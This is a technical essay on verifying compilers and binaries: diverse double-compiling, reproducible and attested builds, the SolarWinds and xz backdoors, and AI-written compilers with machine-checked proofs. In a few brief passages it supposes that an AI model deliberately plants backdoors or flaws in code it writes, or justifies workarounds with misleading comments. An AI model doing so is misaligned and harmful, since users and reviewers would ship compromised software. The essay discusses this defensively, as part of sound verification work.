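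- If the source mixes languages, it must handle all of them. The Ada compiler GNAT is written partly in Ada and partly in C, so testing it would require a compiler, or a set of compilers, for both.
- It must supply the library functions that the source needs, but not the full set that programmers expect.

Speed and optimisation don't matter in the second compiler, and Wheeler prefers a simple one without optimisations because it is easier to check. A model's first attempt at a compiler could therefore be good enough for DDC even if it were far from good enough for everyday use.

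Claude's C compiler mistranslated too many random programs to be a good choice for building a payment executor, but it might still be useful as a second compiler. If one of its bugs affected the source being tested, stage 1 would probably crash or produce the wrong stage 2 binary, and the tester would have a false alarm to investigate. A bug could hide an attack only by accidentally recreating the same backdoor, which is extremely unlikely.

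Language support is a bigger obstacle. Claude's compiler handles only C, so it could not directly compile GCC, which has required a C++ compiler to build since 2013, or the Rust compiler, which is written mainly in Rust. Wheeler allows *t* to be a chain of several programs, so a C compiler could perhaps build an old version of GCC that was written in C, and that version could help build a newer one. Every program in the chain would have to meet the same standard of trust.

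A new compiler isn't automatically independent, either. Wheeler advises against using a second compiler that shares code with the one under test, or that the compiler under test has ever compiled. The Rust compiler built Claude's compiler, so a tester would have to trust the Rust compiler not to have added a matching attack. A tester who also used GCC's assembler and linker, as Carlini did, could get the same backdoor in both of the builds being compared when checking GCC.

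AI-written compilers are also less trustworthy as checks because they are newer than most of the compilers they would check. Someone who tampers with one today can prepare an attack on any compiler that already exists.

Claude may have borrowed heavily from GCC's source, as Lattner thinks, but that matters less here because a model can't learn a backdoor from source code if the backdoor exists only in a binary. A later section covers whether models tend to share ordinary mistakes. A model could deliberately plant a backdoor in the second compiler, but to escape the check, it would have to lead to exactly the same stage 2 binary as the attack in *c*, so whoever planted it would need to know precisely what that attack does.

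The biggest advantage of cheap compilers may be that people can keep them private. An attacker who wants to escape detection by DDC has to guess which second compilers testers will use and tamper with them beforehand. Wheeler therefore suggested that a tester could use a secret compiler. This was once realistic mainly for governments and large companies, but much smaller organisations can now do it. If ten organisations each had a model write a compiler, and all ten tested the same binary and got a match, an attacker would have had to tamper with ten compilers that no outsider had seen. The protection would be weaker if the same Rust compiler had built all ten, because a single backdoor in it might reach all of them.

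Making compilers easier to produce would not remove the other main task, which is finding out why the binaries differ. Wheeler already had a second compiler for the tcc and GCC tests and spent much of the effort on this. AI agents may help here too, since the work involves a lot of patient comparison. But developers could avoid much of it by recording exactly how they build each release and by keeping folder names, dates and uninitialised memory out of the binary.

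## Rebuilding programs from source to check the binaries

DDC is much easier when developers have recorded exactly how they built a compiler, and similar records let people check any other program. Most people install ready-made binaries, even of free software whose source anyone can read. If a build is reproducible, outsiders can check such a binary by rebuilding it from the source and comparing the two. If they differ, the builds used different inputs or somebody tampered with one of them.

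### How to make a build repeatable

Suppose a company sells the payment executor, publishes its source, and wants customers to be able to check the binary. It needs to do four things:

1. Identify the source by the hash of its exact version. A label such as "2.1" is not enough, because somebody can later attach it to different code.
2. List the compiler, libraries and other tools, with their versions, so that a customer can install the same ones.
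3. Stop anything else from affecting the binary.
4. Invite others to rebuild it on their own machines and publish the hashes they get.

The third step takes most of the effort. Many tools write the current time into their output, so two builds a minute apart will have different hashes. Developers usually fix this by having the tools use the date of the last change to the source. Tools may also store the name of the folder where the build ran, as GCC did in Wheeler's test. Developers can leave the name out or have everyone use the same one. Computers can also list the files in a folder in different orders, so a tool should sort files before packing them to keep its output the same.

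Timestamps are the most common reason a rebuilt binary differs from the original. In *reproduce.debian.net*, Levsen (2026) lists the common causes as "timestamps" six times, "build paths" twice, and then "all the rest". Levsen has worked since 2014 on making Debian, a version of Linux, reproducible.

Some conditions will always differ between two machines, and a good build must produce the same binary despite them. Debian's *Reproducible builds* lists the clock, the processor model, the amount of memory, the kernel version and the order of files on disk, among others. Reproducible Builds (2026) describes recent work on two tools that help developers find which conditions affect a build: disorderfs, which deliberately makes the file system behave unpredictably, and diffoscope, which compares two results and locates the differences.

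### Debian and NixOS

On 9 May 2026, rebuilders could exactly reproduce 97.2% of the packages for ordinary 64-bit PCs in forky, the version of Debian then in preparation. Levsen reported 95.6% for trixie, the current stable version, and about 91% for forky on two less common types of processor. The rate for trixie's security updates was only 82.7%. Only 15 source packages caused that shortfall, but people tend to install security updates quickly, so being able to check them would be useful.

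The Reproducible Builds project also runs a harsher test, varying the conditions between builds. It lists 95.4% of forky's packages as passing.

In May, Debian's release team started blocking new packages that rebuilders can't reproduce and existing packages that stop being reproducible (*bits from the release team*, 2026). Maintainers can ask for exceptions, and older packages that were never reproducible can stay for now. Users can also run a command that checks the packages installed on their own computer. In Levsen's example, 60 of 2,268 were not reproducible.

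These figures are impressive for a collection of this size, but few people do the checking. Levsen counted five or six rebuilders for Debian, and Debian's list of known rebuilders has six entries, four with an address that outsiders can consult. Levsen, who runs one of the four, asked the audience whether they wanted to put all their trust in him. Each additional rebuilder is another machine that an attacker would have to tamper with.

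The six rebuilders are also not fully independent, because they all use the same compiler binary. To get an identical binary, each one installs the exact tool versions listed in the file that Debian saved when it first built the package. Their agreement is therefore good evidence that nobody tampered with the build machine, but almost no evidence about the compiler.

NixOS, the version of Linux from the strip experiment, fixes the build environment more strictly than Debian by letting each build use only the tools defined in its recipe. *A Decade of Software Reproducibility in the Nix Package Ecosystem* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2026) reports more than 1.3 million rebuilds of packages from 29 points in the collection's history. Nearly all the old packages could still be built, but only 35% of those from the earliest years came out identical, compared with up to 93% of those from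 2024. Besides fixing the environment, developers had to stop programs from storing dates and other varying details. They did so while the collection grew to around 100,000 packages, which is strong evidence against the common view that reproducibility is impractical at scale.

For the smaller set of packages behind NixOS's minimal installer, NixOS reported a rate of 96.59% in February 2025.

NixOS has a promising way to get more people to check binaries. *Lila* (Malka and Engelen, 2026) presents a system that collects results from builds participants were already running on their own computers. After each build, it signs a report of the recipe used and the resulting hash, then sends the report to a shared server. A small group of users had sent more than 150,000 reports by early 2026. Everyone still depends on one server to collect and publish the results, but the server can't easily forge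 a match because each participant signs their own reports.

A program that is reproducible now may not be reproducible later. In a study summarised by Reproducible Builds, researchers tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that F-Droid, a catalogue of free Android apps, had previously reproduced. They built 83%, and 94% of those were still identical. Most of the failures happened because something the build needed was no longer available. A company that expects to check its executor years from now should therefore keep its own copies of the tools needed to build it.

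### Package registries

Debian and NixOS build their packages on their own machines, so they know how they built them. The registries that most programmers use, such as those for Python and JavaScript, let developers build packages wherever they like and upload the result, and keep no full record of how each package was made. An executor may depend on dozens of such packages, and coding agents install more.

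Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, measured how often an outsider could check these packages automatically. They sampled 34,005 from four registries, looked for the source of each, rebuilt it with the standard commands and compared the result with the published file. They accepted three kinds of match:

- The two files are identical.
- The files inside are identical, but the archive that holds them differs in details such as dates.
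- The only differences are in parts that don't run, which the researchers had listed in advance.

Some packages came with a signed build record that named the source and the automated workflow that built the package. Such packages are rare (2.0% to 6.6%, depending on the registry), so the researchers sampled them separately. The table combines their figures for how many packages they could rebuild and how many of those matched.

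| Registry | Verified, no build record | Verified, with build record | Part of the gap due to the record itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crates.io (Rust) | 65% | 84% | 0.8 points |
| npm (JavaScript) | 27% | 53% | 1.5 points |
| PyPI (Python) | 32% | 75% | 3.6 points |
| RubyGems (Ruby) | 56% | 72% | −0.9 points |

The true rates for whole registries are lower, because the researchers left out packages with no link to any public source.

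For the last column, Solarin and colleagues took the packages that had build records, ignored the records, and searched for the source themselves. They verified nearly as many packages as with the records. Projects that publish build records are easier to check mainly because they are more careful in other ways, so making every project publish them would probably help much less than one would expect from the middle columns.

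The main problem was missing information about the original build, not unpredictable builds. When the researchers built a package twice on their own machine, they got identical files at least 93% of the time in every registry. One Python package, tidesurf, was originally built with version 3.2.3 of a code generator called Cython, but the version wasn't recorded. The rebuild used version 3.2.6, which generated different code. In a closer look at 134 packages, 61% of the causes of mismatches were unrecorded tool versions, files that the release workflow generated, or changes that the workflow made to the source. Running the original workflow again improved the result for only 5 of 210 packages.

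A coding agent did much of this diagnosis, the kind of comparison that took up much of Wheeler's time. The agent had to correct each suspected cause and show that the match improved, which helps guard against plausible but wrong explanations. A second agent reviewed its conclusions.

In *No Snake Oil*, Dietrich and White (2026) started with 12,180 popular Python releases and set aside those containing compiled code, which are harder to reproduce. They tried to rebuild the remaining 10,449 with two tools, Oracle's macaron and Google's oss-rebuild. Macaron rebuilt 68.0% of them and oss-rebuild 56.5%. Only 15.4% of macaron's rebuilds and 19.1% of oss-rebuild's were identical to the published file, so each tool exactly reproduced about one release in ten.

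Many of the differences were trivial. Python's packaging tools write their own version number into each package, and each package contains a list of its files' hashes, so changing one file also changes the list. Dietrich and White wrote a program that ignores harmless differences like these and records which rules it applied. It accepted 60.2% of macaron's rebuilds and 78.9% of oss-rebuild's, counting only rebuilds that started from matching source.

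Their work also shows that a signed build record can point to the wrong source even when nobody has forged anything. Macaron's rebuild of version 1.5.2 of the freezegun package produced version 1.5.1, because the record named the commit that had started the release workflow, and the workflow had then changed the version number in a later commit. Solarin and colleagues found the same problem in other packages.

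Accepting near matches is risky because an attacker can hide something in whatever the comparison leaves out. Solarin and colleagues' list includes a Python file called METADATA, which also declares the other packages that a user must install. A check that ignored the whole file could miss a malicious package added to those declarations. Dietrich and White's program still compares them, which is safer.

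Malka and colleagues argue that NixOS's high reproducibility rates make looser comparisons unnecessary. This is a fair point where one organisation controls the build, so a company building its own executor should insist on identical files. The argument is less convincing for packages built by thousands of strangers, where the realistic alternative to accepting a near match is often no check.

### Attested builds

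Some builds are very hard to make identical, and some customers don't want to rebuild anything. An attested build instead provides signed evidence of how one particular build took place. In *Kettle*, Arko and Asad (2026) describe such a system, which they developed at the company Confidential.ai. It relies on a feature of recent AMD and Intel processors that runs a virtual machine in encrypted memory, which the computer's owner and operating system can't read or alter through software.

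A build works as follows:

1. The processor computes a hash of everything it loads to start the virtual machine, including the kernel and Kettle itself.
2. Kettle fetches the source and the packages it depends on, checks them against their expected hashes, and runs the build.
3. Kettle writes a record with the hashes of the source, packages, tools and finished program.
4. The processor signs a report that contains the start-up hash and the hash of Kettle's record. The signing key never leaves the chip.

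A customer can then check that the signature is genuine, that the start-up hash belongs to a known release of Kettle, and that the record and program have the right hashes. This takes very little computing, and it works even if repeating the build would produce a different binary.

The customer still has to know which start-up hash to expect. Kettle's developers make Kettle and its virtual machine reproducible, so anyone can rebuild them and compute the hash. Attested builds therefore still need reproducible builds, but they reduce the number of programs that have to be reproducible from thousands to one.

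Kettle requires customers to trust the chip maker. Researchers have repeatedly found flaws in this kind of hardware, and Arko and Asad exclude attacks that involve physically tampering with the machine. A more immediate weakness is that the build runs in the same virtual machine as Kettle. Builds often execute code from the project and its packages, so a malicious package might be able to interfere with the program recording the build. An earlier design by Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) prevents this by putting the build in a separate sandbox, which Arko and Asad list as future work. They give no figures on how many real projects Kettle can build or how long it takes, so it is better to treat Kettle as a plausible design than as a proven one.

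An attested build also records a bad tool as accurately as a good one. If the compiler contains a backdoor, the record will hold the correct hash of that compiler.

### SolarWinds

Two well-known attacks are good tests of these methods. In 2020, investigators discovered a backdoor in Orion, a SolarWinds program that many businesses and government agencies used to manage their networks. The attackers had installed a program on SolarWinds's build system. As Malka and colleagues recount in their paper on strip, this program waited for the compiler to start and then rewrote one source file during the build. The stored source remained clean, so reviewing it would have revealed nothing. SolarWinds signed the result and sent it to customers as a normal update. The signature was genuine, but it identified only who had released the update.

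A rebuild on a clean machine would have produced a binary without the backdoor, and the hashes would have differed. Reproducible builds are best at catching this kind of attack, but catching this one would have required two things. First, Orion's build would have had to be reproducible already. Otherwise the backdoor would have been one difference among many harmless ones, and people who see a mismatch after every build soon stop investigating. Second, somebody would have had to do the rebuild on a machine that the attackers had not reached. Orion's source was not public, so only SolarWinds or an outside firm with access to it could have done this, and a second build server on the same network might also have been infected.

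An attested build would probably have stopped this attack too. A program on the host computer could not have rewritten the file inside the encrypted virtual machine, and adding the program to the virtual machine's image would have changed the start-up hash.

### The xz backdoor

The backdoor in xz is a much harder case. Xz is a compression tool included in most Linux distributions, and on some of them the remote login program also loads its library. In early 2024, a developer who had spent about two years earning trust on the project released two versions with a backdoor that could give the attacker control of affected machines. Andres Freund, an engineer, found it that March after noticing that remote logins took about half a second longer than usual. By then it had reached test versions of several distributions, including Debian.

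The attacker had split the backdoor in two. The harmful code was in the project's public repository, disguised as damaged files for testing the decompressor. The script that extracted it and added it to the library was only in the release package, the bundle of source files that distributions download and build from.

If a rebuilder had built Debian's source for xz again with the same tools, the result would have contained the same backdoor, and the hashes would have matched. Debian's source came from the release package, which included the script that added the backdoor. The binary did correspond to the source Debian had used, but that source had been tampered with before Debian built it.

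A different comparison would have revealed the backdoor. Malka and Engelen cite Malka's proposal to build the program from both the release package and the public repository, then compare the results. The repository lacked the script, so the build from it would not have contained the backdoor. As with SolarWinds, the two builds would have to match when nothing was wrong, or nobody would take a difference seriously.

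People could also have compared the release's source files directly with the repository's, but release packages for C programs normally contain build scripts that the repository lacks, because developers generate them just before a release, so one more did not look odd. Checkers also have to know which version of the repository to compare with. Reproducible Builds describes VCAligner, a tool by Li and colleagues that finds the right version from the contents of the files instead of the label. Relying on labels failed for 15% of 2,984 Python packages, and auditing those would have meant going through more than 10.3 million commits. VCAligner reduced the total to under 65,000. It also separates added files from changed ones, and would have listed the xz script as added.

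Debian now also has a service, Debaudit, that checks its source packages before anyone builds them.

None of this would have helped if the attacker had also put the script in the public repository, because both builds would then have contained the backdoor and matched. That would have been riskier, since other developers could have seen the script, but they had already accepted the disguised test files without noticing anything wrong. In projects where few people read the changes, an attacker may not need to hide anything outside the repository. The same applies to the software company in an earlier section, which merged AI-written changes without human review.

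### Bootstrap seeds

Rebuilding also fails to reveal a backdoor if every rebuilder starts with the same tampered tools. In the strip experiment, one altered program in the bootstrap seed put a backdoor into nearly everything built from it. Anyone who repeats that build with the same seed gets identical binaries, including the backdoor. Six rebuilders could all report matching hashes, which would make the build look more trustworthy than if nobody had checked.

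One remedy is to rebuild with unrelated tools, as DDC does. Another is to make the seed so small that people can check it by hand. The Linux distribution Guix has done this with what its developers call a full-source bootstrap. According to Malka and colleagues, its seed is only a few hundred bytes. (The paragraph before this one would not fit in it.)

The seed is a program that does one thing: it turns pairs of typed digits into bytes. A person can write a slightly more useful program as a list of such digits, with comments, and have the seed convert it. From there Guix climbs in steps:

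1. A series of very simple assemblers, each built with the one before.
2. A compiler for a small part of the C language.
3. GNU Mes, which combines a small interpreter with a somewhat better C compiler.
4. The small compiler tcc, which Wheeler used in his first test.
5. An old version of GCC, then newer versions up to the current one.

At every step, people can read the tool's source and see which earlier tool built it. A self-copying backdoor in an old GCC binary cannot enter the build, because Guix uses no GCC binary until it has built one.

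NixOS has moved toward the same goal by using a smaller seed on some platforms. Kettle's developers build their releases with StageX, a set of tools that also uses a full-source bootstrap. A customer who trusts an attested build can therefore, in principle, trace it back to readable source.

Even with a small seed, someone has to check the source of every tool built from it, and the earliest tools are written in unusual languages that few people know. The chain also includes very old software, such as GCC 2.95.3, from 2001, and a C library of similar age. Their age offers some protection, since an attacker would have had to plant a flaw more than twenty years ago, but these are large programs that nobody maintains any more, and Guix has to modify some of them to make them build. A backdoor in any of that source would carry over into every later tool, and comparing rebuilds would not reveal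 it because they would all match.

The bootstrap also depends on some binaries outside the seed. It runs on a computer that already has a working kernel, and Guix uses a prebuilt copy of the Guile programming language to run its build recipes. Either could alter the results. The bootstrap therefore greatly reduces the unreadable code that people must trust, but doesn't eliminate it.

An AI model might shorten the bootstrap by writing a C compiler simple enough for Mes to compile and good enough to build a recent GCC, which would make the old versions unnecessary. Claude's C compiler could not currently do this because it needs a Rust compiler, which comes much later in the bootstrap. It is also doubtful that replacing old code that a few people have read with new code that nobody has read would help, unless the new compiler were much smaller.

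### Whether a prompt is source code

All these methods start from source code, but when a model writes the program, it is less obvious what counts as the source. The GNU General Public License, a common licence for free software, defines source code as "the preferred form of the work for making modifications to it." For most programs, this is the text that programmers type. But when the Bun port went wrong, Sumner changed the agents' instructions and let them redo the work instead of correcting the Rust code by hand. By this definition, the instructions were arguably the source, and the Rust code was more like compiler output.

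A prompt is very poor source code for checking a binary, because the same prompt can produce different programs. A model asked twice for a payment executor with a $50,000 limit might store amounts as 64-bit numbers the first time and 32-bit numbers the second. Both would be reasonable readings of the request, but only one would be safe. Thinking Machines found that a model's answers can vary even at temperature zero.

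Since Thinking Machines published its fix, the developers of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running models, have added similar modes. Replaying logged responses also gives the same code every time, but only because somebody stored that code the first time.

Even when a model gives the same output each time for a single request, repeating a whole project is much harder. To regenerate the Rust version of Bun, an outsider would need the same pre-release model, the same software and type of chip to run it on, every result that the agents' tools returned, and the same order of events among up to 64 agents working at once. Companies rarely publish the weights of their leading models, and they eventually retire old models. The F-Droid researchers found that old apps no longer built mainly because something the build needed was missing, and an outsider cannot replace a retired model.

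If someone managed to regenerate exactly the same code, that would show that nobody had altered it between the model and the repository, but not that the code was correct or free of flaws planted by the model, since the regenerated code would contain the same flaws.

DDC does not solve this problem either, because it relies on a programming language that defines what each program should do, and an ordinary prompt leaves many decisions open. Two models that nobody has tampered with will make those decisions differently, and no further step removes the differences between their programs, so a mismatch would not be evidence of tampering.

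Checking must therefore start with the stored code. Reviewers can read it, its hash identifies it exactly, and a reproducible build can show that a binary came from it. The prompts and the name of the model are still worth keeping, because investigators who find a flaw will want to know what else the same model wrote.

Developers can undo this by accident if they have a model generate code during the release. Rebuilders would then have no stored version to start from and would probably get different code each time. Solarin and colleagues already found many packages they couldn't match because a release workflow had generated or changed files, mostly with ordinary deterministic tools. In both cases, developers can fix the problem by saving the generated code in the repository, letting people review it there, and building the release from that copy.

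## Compilers that AI writes together with a correctness proof

Matching hashes can show which source a compiler's binary came from, but not whether the compiler is correct. A formal proof addresses correctness directly. In 2026, AI models wrote several compilers, or large parts of them, together with computer-checked proofs about their behavior. Specialists used to spend years on proofs like these.

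### Why the author no longer matters

People write these proofs in a proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq. Both are languages for writing programs and for stating and proving theorems about them. A small component called the proof kernel checks each step against fixed rules of logic, then accepts or rejects the proof. A computer can routinely check a proof that took months to find.

The kernel checks only the theorem and the proof, so it makes no difference whether an expert or a model wrote them. It also ignores comments, whereas a good explanation can mislead someone who reviews ordinary code. During the Bun port, for example, Claude wrote long comments to justify its workarounds.

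The author's honesty also makes no difference. If a compiler comes with a theorem that it translates every program correctly, a model that planted a mistranslation in it would have to prove a false statement. The kernel should reject that proof just as it would if the bug were accidental, unless the kernel has a soundness bug, which a later section covers.

Somebody still has to read the theorem, because the kernel accepts a valid proof even if the statement it proves is useless. Somebody also has to check for gaps, because Lean lets users write "sorry" in place of a missing proof and keep working. Lean can list the assumptions each theorem depends on, including any such gaps.

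### Semantic preservation

The main theorem about a compiler is usually semantic preservation: every behaviour of the compiled program is one that the source program allows. If B stands for the set of things a program can do, this means B(compiled) ⊆ B(source). Take two lines of C:

```
total = f() + g();
printf("%d", total);
```

Suppose a program prints the value of `f() + g()`, where `f` prints "a" and returns 2, and `g` prints "b" and returns 3. In C, either function may run first, so the source allows two behaviours, printing "ab5" or printing "ba5". A compiled program that always prints "ab5" is correct, but one that prints "ab6", or prints "ab5" and then deletes a file, is not.

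A compiler with this property could not make the payment executor from the first section approve $60,000, which the executor's source never allows. The compiled program would still approve $42,949,673.96, because the source allows that amount.

The usual proof compares the source program and the compiled program step by step. It defines when their states match, then shows that after any step from matching states, the two programs can reach matching states again. If they match at the start, they therefore match for the whole run.

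### Proving the compiler or checking each translation

One approach is to prove the compiler correct once, for every program it could compile. The best-known example is CompCert, a C compiler that people wrote and proved correct in Rocq. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that CompCert's first verified version took about three person-years of work over five years. But a change to the compiler can break the proof, and somebody then has to repair it.

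Credible compilation, also called translation validation, instead checks each translation as it happens. The compiler produces a certificate with its output, and a small checker accepts or rejects it. Suppose an optimisation changes the second of these lines:

| Before | After |
|---|---|
| `x = 5` | `x = 5` |
| `y = x + 1` | `y = 6` |

The certificate contains the claim that `x` equals 5 just before the second line. The checker confirms that the first line makes this true and that 5 + 1 is 6. This check doesn't depend on how the optimiser found the shortcut. If the optimiser had made a mistake, the checker would reject the certificate and the compiler could use the original lines instead.

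This arrangement requires trust in the checker but not in the optimiser, so the checker's developers can prove once that whenever it accepts a certificate, the new program does only what the old one allows. The tool that removed the compiler from seL4's list of assumptions works similarly, by verifying the compiler's output.

### How Axon works

Axon combines both approaches. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler in Lean* (Rinard, 2026) presents it as the first verified compiler from a programming language to assembly developed entirely by a coding agent. The agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, wrote the language definition, the compiler, a model of the processor and all the proofs in 34 days. The result is 38,188 lines of Lean, excluding blank lines and comments, of which 30,997 state or prove theorems. Rinard supervised the work but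 did not read the verified code.

Axon's language is much simpler than C. It has numbers, true-or-false values, one-dimensional arrays, `if` and `while`, but programmers can't define their own procedures. The compiler works in five steps:

1. A parser turns the program's text into a syntax tree.
2. The compiler checks that the tree is well formed, for example that the types match, and flattens it into simple commands. `y = (a + b) * c` becomes `t = a + b` followed by `y = t * c`.
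3. Optimisations rewrite these commands, each with a certificate.
4. A code generator turns the commands into instructions for Arm processors.
5. A printer writes the instructions out as text for an ordinary assembler.

Claude proved the flattening and the code generator correct once and for all. Every program has to pass through them, so if a checker rejected their output, the user would get no program at all. They also change less often than the optimisations, and their proofs mostly go through the language's constructs one at a time. An optimisation is optional, so the compiler can discard it if the certificate fails. (The next section covers the parser, the printer and everything else that has no proof.)

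Each certificate lists facts about the old and new programs at particular points, such as "this variable equals 5", and facts that connect the two, such as "this variable in the new program equals that one in the old". The checker confirms that these facts hold and that they are enough to show that the new program is a faithful version of the old one. The checker has about 1,000 lines of code and more than 4,500 lines of proof, while all the optimisations total only about 1,350 lines. Rinard thinks the effort is justified because the optimisations can then change freely.

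Three kinds of theorem cover the path from syntax tree to assembly:

- *Characterisation*: the compiled program can only finish, stop with a divide-by-zero error, stop because it tried to read or write outside an array, or run forever.
- *Refinement*: whichever of these the compiled program does, the source program could do too. If it finishes, the variables and arrays in the source program have the same final values.
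- *Totality*: the compiler produces a program for every well-formed syntax tree.

Refinement is Axon's version of semantic preservation. Totality matters because a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy the other two.

### What each technique caught

Axon was storing values in register x18, which macOS reserves for its own use. The bug showed up when a test program gave different output from its reference version. A proof could easily have missed it, because Axon's model describes the processor but not the operating system's rules for using it.

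The certificate checker caught a faulty optimisation that moves constants out of loops. The optimisation assumed that a variable set to a constant somewhere in a loop keeps that value throughout, which is false if the loop sets it to two different constants. The checker rejected the certificate for such a loop but could still accept certificates for ordinary loops, so Axon could safely use the optimisation even though it was wrong in general.

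The correctness proof exposed a gap in the code generator, which produced no instruction for copying a floating-point number from a variable kept in memory to one kept in a register. The proof failed until Claude added the missing case. A test would have found this only if its variables happened to be stored that way.

The proofs give much stronger evidence that Axon's core translates correctly than the test suites gave for Claude's C compiler. But Axon is still a research compiler. On 24 standard numerical benchmarks, the programs it compiled took on average 2.18 times as long to run as those from GNU's Fortran compiler at a normal optimisation level. Axon took 103 seconds to compile the slowest benchmark, while the Fortran compiler took 0.14 seconds. For the simpler optimisations, checking certificates took up most of the added compile time.

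### Changing a compiler without a new proof

People keep changing the compilers they use, so a proof has limited value if it takes weeks to redo after every change. Certificates can avoid this. In Rinard's best example, he asked Claude to read Axon's assembly output and suggest improvements. Claude proposed a new rule for choosing which variables to keep in registers and which to move to memory. It wrote the new code within several minutes and finished testing it in less than an hour, and programs ran up to 1.85 times as fast. No proof had to change, because the checker examines every register allocation anyway, so Rinard could use the new version immediately without reading it.

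Rinard's *Quantitative Comparison of Credible Compilation and Verification In Coding Agent Compiler Development* (2026) then measured the difference. An agent implemented three optimisations for Axon, each once with a full proof and once with certificates. The full proofs took roughly ten times as much development effort. The agent also chose slower algorithms for the fully proved versions and repeatedly narrowed what they covered, to make the proofs easier. The versions with certificates were therefore often faster, even including the time to check the certificates. The optimisations were fairly simple and all in one compiler, so the factor of ten may not apply elsewhere.

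Certificates also change the purpose of testing. A bad optimisation in Axon makes programs slower but not incorrect, so *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026) describes tests that look for rejected certificates. A script generates programs, compiles them and records each rejection with its reason. An agent can then repair the optimisation, the certificate or the checker. Sometimes the checker is too strict and rejects a sound change. An agent that loosens the checker must also repair the proof that the checker is correct, so it can't get a bad optimisation accepted by weakening the check.

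Certificates help less when the language changes. New features in Axon's language often required changes throughout the compiler and its proofs. Some optimisations also needed reasoning that the checker didn't yet support, and one extension of the checker took from day 22 to day 24. New features usually worked long before Claude had proved them correct, so Axon was unverified for most of the project. A company in the same position would be tempted to release features before finishing their proofs.

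Existing compilers can use this approach too. Rinard mentions two older systems that researchers used to find bugs in LLVM by checking its translations. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (2026) uses language models for the same task.

### Adapting a proof that people had written

Models can also extend a compiler that people have partly proved correct. CertiCoq compiles programs written in Rocq's own language. One of its steps gives every intermediate result a name, much as Axon's flattening does. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 proved this step correct. The proof has about 7,800 lines and took about 96 hours. Human experts had spent several months on a 5,300-line proof of a closely related step.

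That comparison favors the model, because the experts had to invent the method, whereas Claude had their finished proof as a template. But the task was still hard. One of the people behind the experiment had tried it by hand and given up. Claude also got stuck when it tried to complete that attempt, and succeeded only after starting again from the template.

Paraskevopoulou explained how the two proofs corresponded, chose which cases Claude should tackle next, and noticed that Claude's first version of the main theorem lacked a part the rest of the proof needed. She also corrected two commands by hand near the end. She worked on other things in the meantime and did not record her hours.

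The theorem covers only programs that finish. The experts' proof also covered programs that run forever, with a method that requires the translated program to take at least as many steps as the original. Claude found a counterexample in which the original takes three steps and the translation takes two. It explained the problem correctly but couldn't solve it.

### Moving CompCert to Lean

CompCert4Lean is a much larger adaptation. Wang and colleagues had agents translate the verified core of CompCert from Rocq to Lean and prove it correct again there. One expert directed the agents, which used GPT-5.6 Sol and later GPT-6 Astra. The resulting theorem establishes semantic preservation from C's syntax tree to assembly for ordinary PC processors. Like CompCert's theorem, it doesn't guarantee what happens after a program does something that C leaves undefined, such as reading past the end of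 an array.

The agents first translated only the definitions and theorem statements, and other agents compared these with the originals before most of the proving began. This took about 59% of the tokens recorded in the project. It was worth doing because the first round found 1,091 theorems that the translators had reduced to "True", which is trivial to prove. The agents then proved most of the 4,908 items on their list without help. The expert had to guide them file by file through the last 471.

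Of the expert's 1,071 messages, nearly nine in ten were about organising the work, and only three suggested a technical solution. But the agents had a complete and well-documented compiler to copy, so the result is better evidence that they can translate a huge proof than that they could have devised one.

The new compiler can build real programs, including the database SQLite, which has over 230,000 lines of code. The programs it compiles run about as fast as those compiled by the original CompCert, though compiling takes around twice as long.

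Wang and colleagues then tested whether an agent could improve the compiler while keeping its proof. They gave GPT-6 Astra 24 hours on the Lean version and 24 on the Rocq version. On Lean, it added three new optimisations and proved them correct without human help. Programs compiled with the improved Lean version ran 11.7% faster than with the original CompCert, compared with 2.3% for the Rocq version. The Lean run shows that a model can now add a fully proved optimisation to a serious compiler within a day, so the tenfold advantage of certificates may not last long. With only one run on each version, the results are weak evidence that Lean is easier for agents. Two other models, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash and Kimi K3.1, made the compiler's output somewhat faster but added no newly proved optimisations.

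### A proof about the binary itself

The theorems about Axon, CertiCoq and CompCert4Lean are about source code, so other tools still have to turn that source into a binary correctly. *SafeJIT* (Ebner, 2026) avoids relying on those tools by proving a theorem about the binary. SafeJIT is a small JavaScript engine with a just-in-time compiler, which translates frequently used parts of a program into machine code while the program runs. Attackers often target such compilers because a web page can supply the program they translate.

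Agents running Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the engine in C and proved that its binaries for two processor families never crash, whatever JavaScript they receive. Here "crash" includes executing an illegal instruction, accessing memory the program is not allowed to use, and making a malformed request to the operating system. The proof also covers all the machine code the engine could generate.

The theorem covers SafeJIT's safety, but not whether it runs JavaScript correctly. The engine could print 6 for 2 + 3 and still satisfy the theorem. Ebner chose to prove safety because attackers usually need to break it first, and because the proof doesn't require a precise definition of all of JavaScript.

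This approach removes the C compiler, assembler and linker from the trusted computing base, which gives some protection against trusting-trust attacks. If a tampered GCC had added code to SafeJIT, the code would be in the binary that the agents analysed, and they could not have completed the proof if that code could cause a crash. But the theorem alone would not rule out a backdoor that never caused a crash, such as one that overwrote a file.

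SafeJIT also uses an idea similar to credible compilation. To speed up loops on one of the two processor families, the compiler guesses the types of some variables. The generated code tests these guesses as it runs, in place of a proof that they are right. If one is wrong, the code returns to the slower interpreter, so a wrong guess only slows the program down.

On the fifth day, Ebner noticed that the agents weren't using separation logic, a standard method for reasoning about one part of memory at a time. He told them to use it, which was his most important technical instruction, and they had to convert about 28,000 lines of proof. He also had an agent based on a different AI model look for unrealistic assumptions. This agent found that the processor model used in the proof left out the instruction cache, where a processor may keep old copies of instructions after a program has replaced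 them. SafeJIT sent the operating system a request to clear this cache but never checked whether the request had succeeded. The proof failed once the agents corrected the processor model, so they fixed the engine.

### Using the old program as the specification

A company may not need a new compiler but only a faster version of a program it already has. Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, had agents rewrite functions to run faster and prove that each new version *f*′ gives the same result as the old version *f*:

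*f*(*x*) = *f*′(*x*) for every input *x*.

The old function serves as the specification, so nobody has to write a separate one. In one example, the old code found a square root by trying 1, 2, 3 and so on until the square was too big. The agent replaced this loop with a library function that made the code 21 times as fast, and proved that the two always return the same result.

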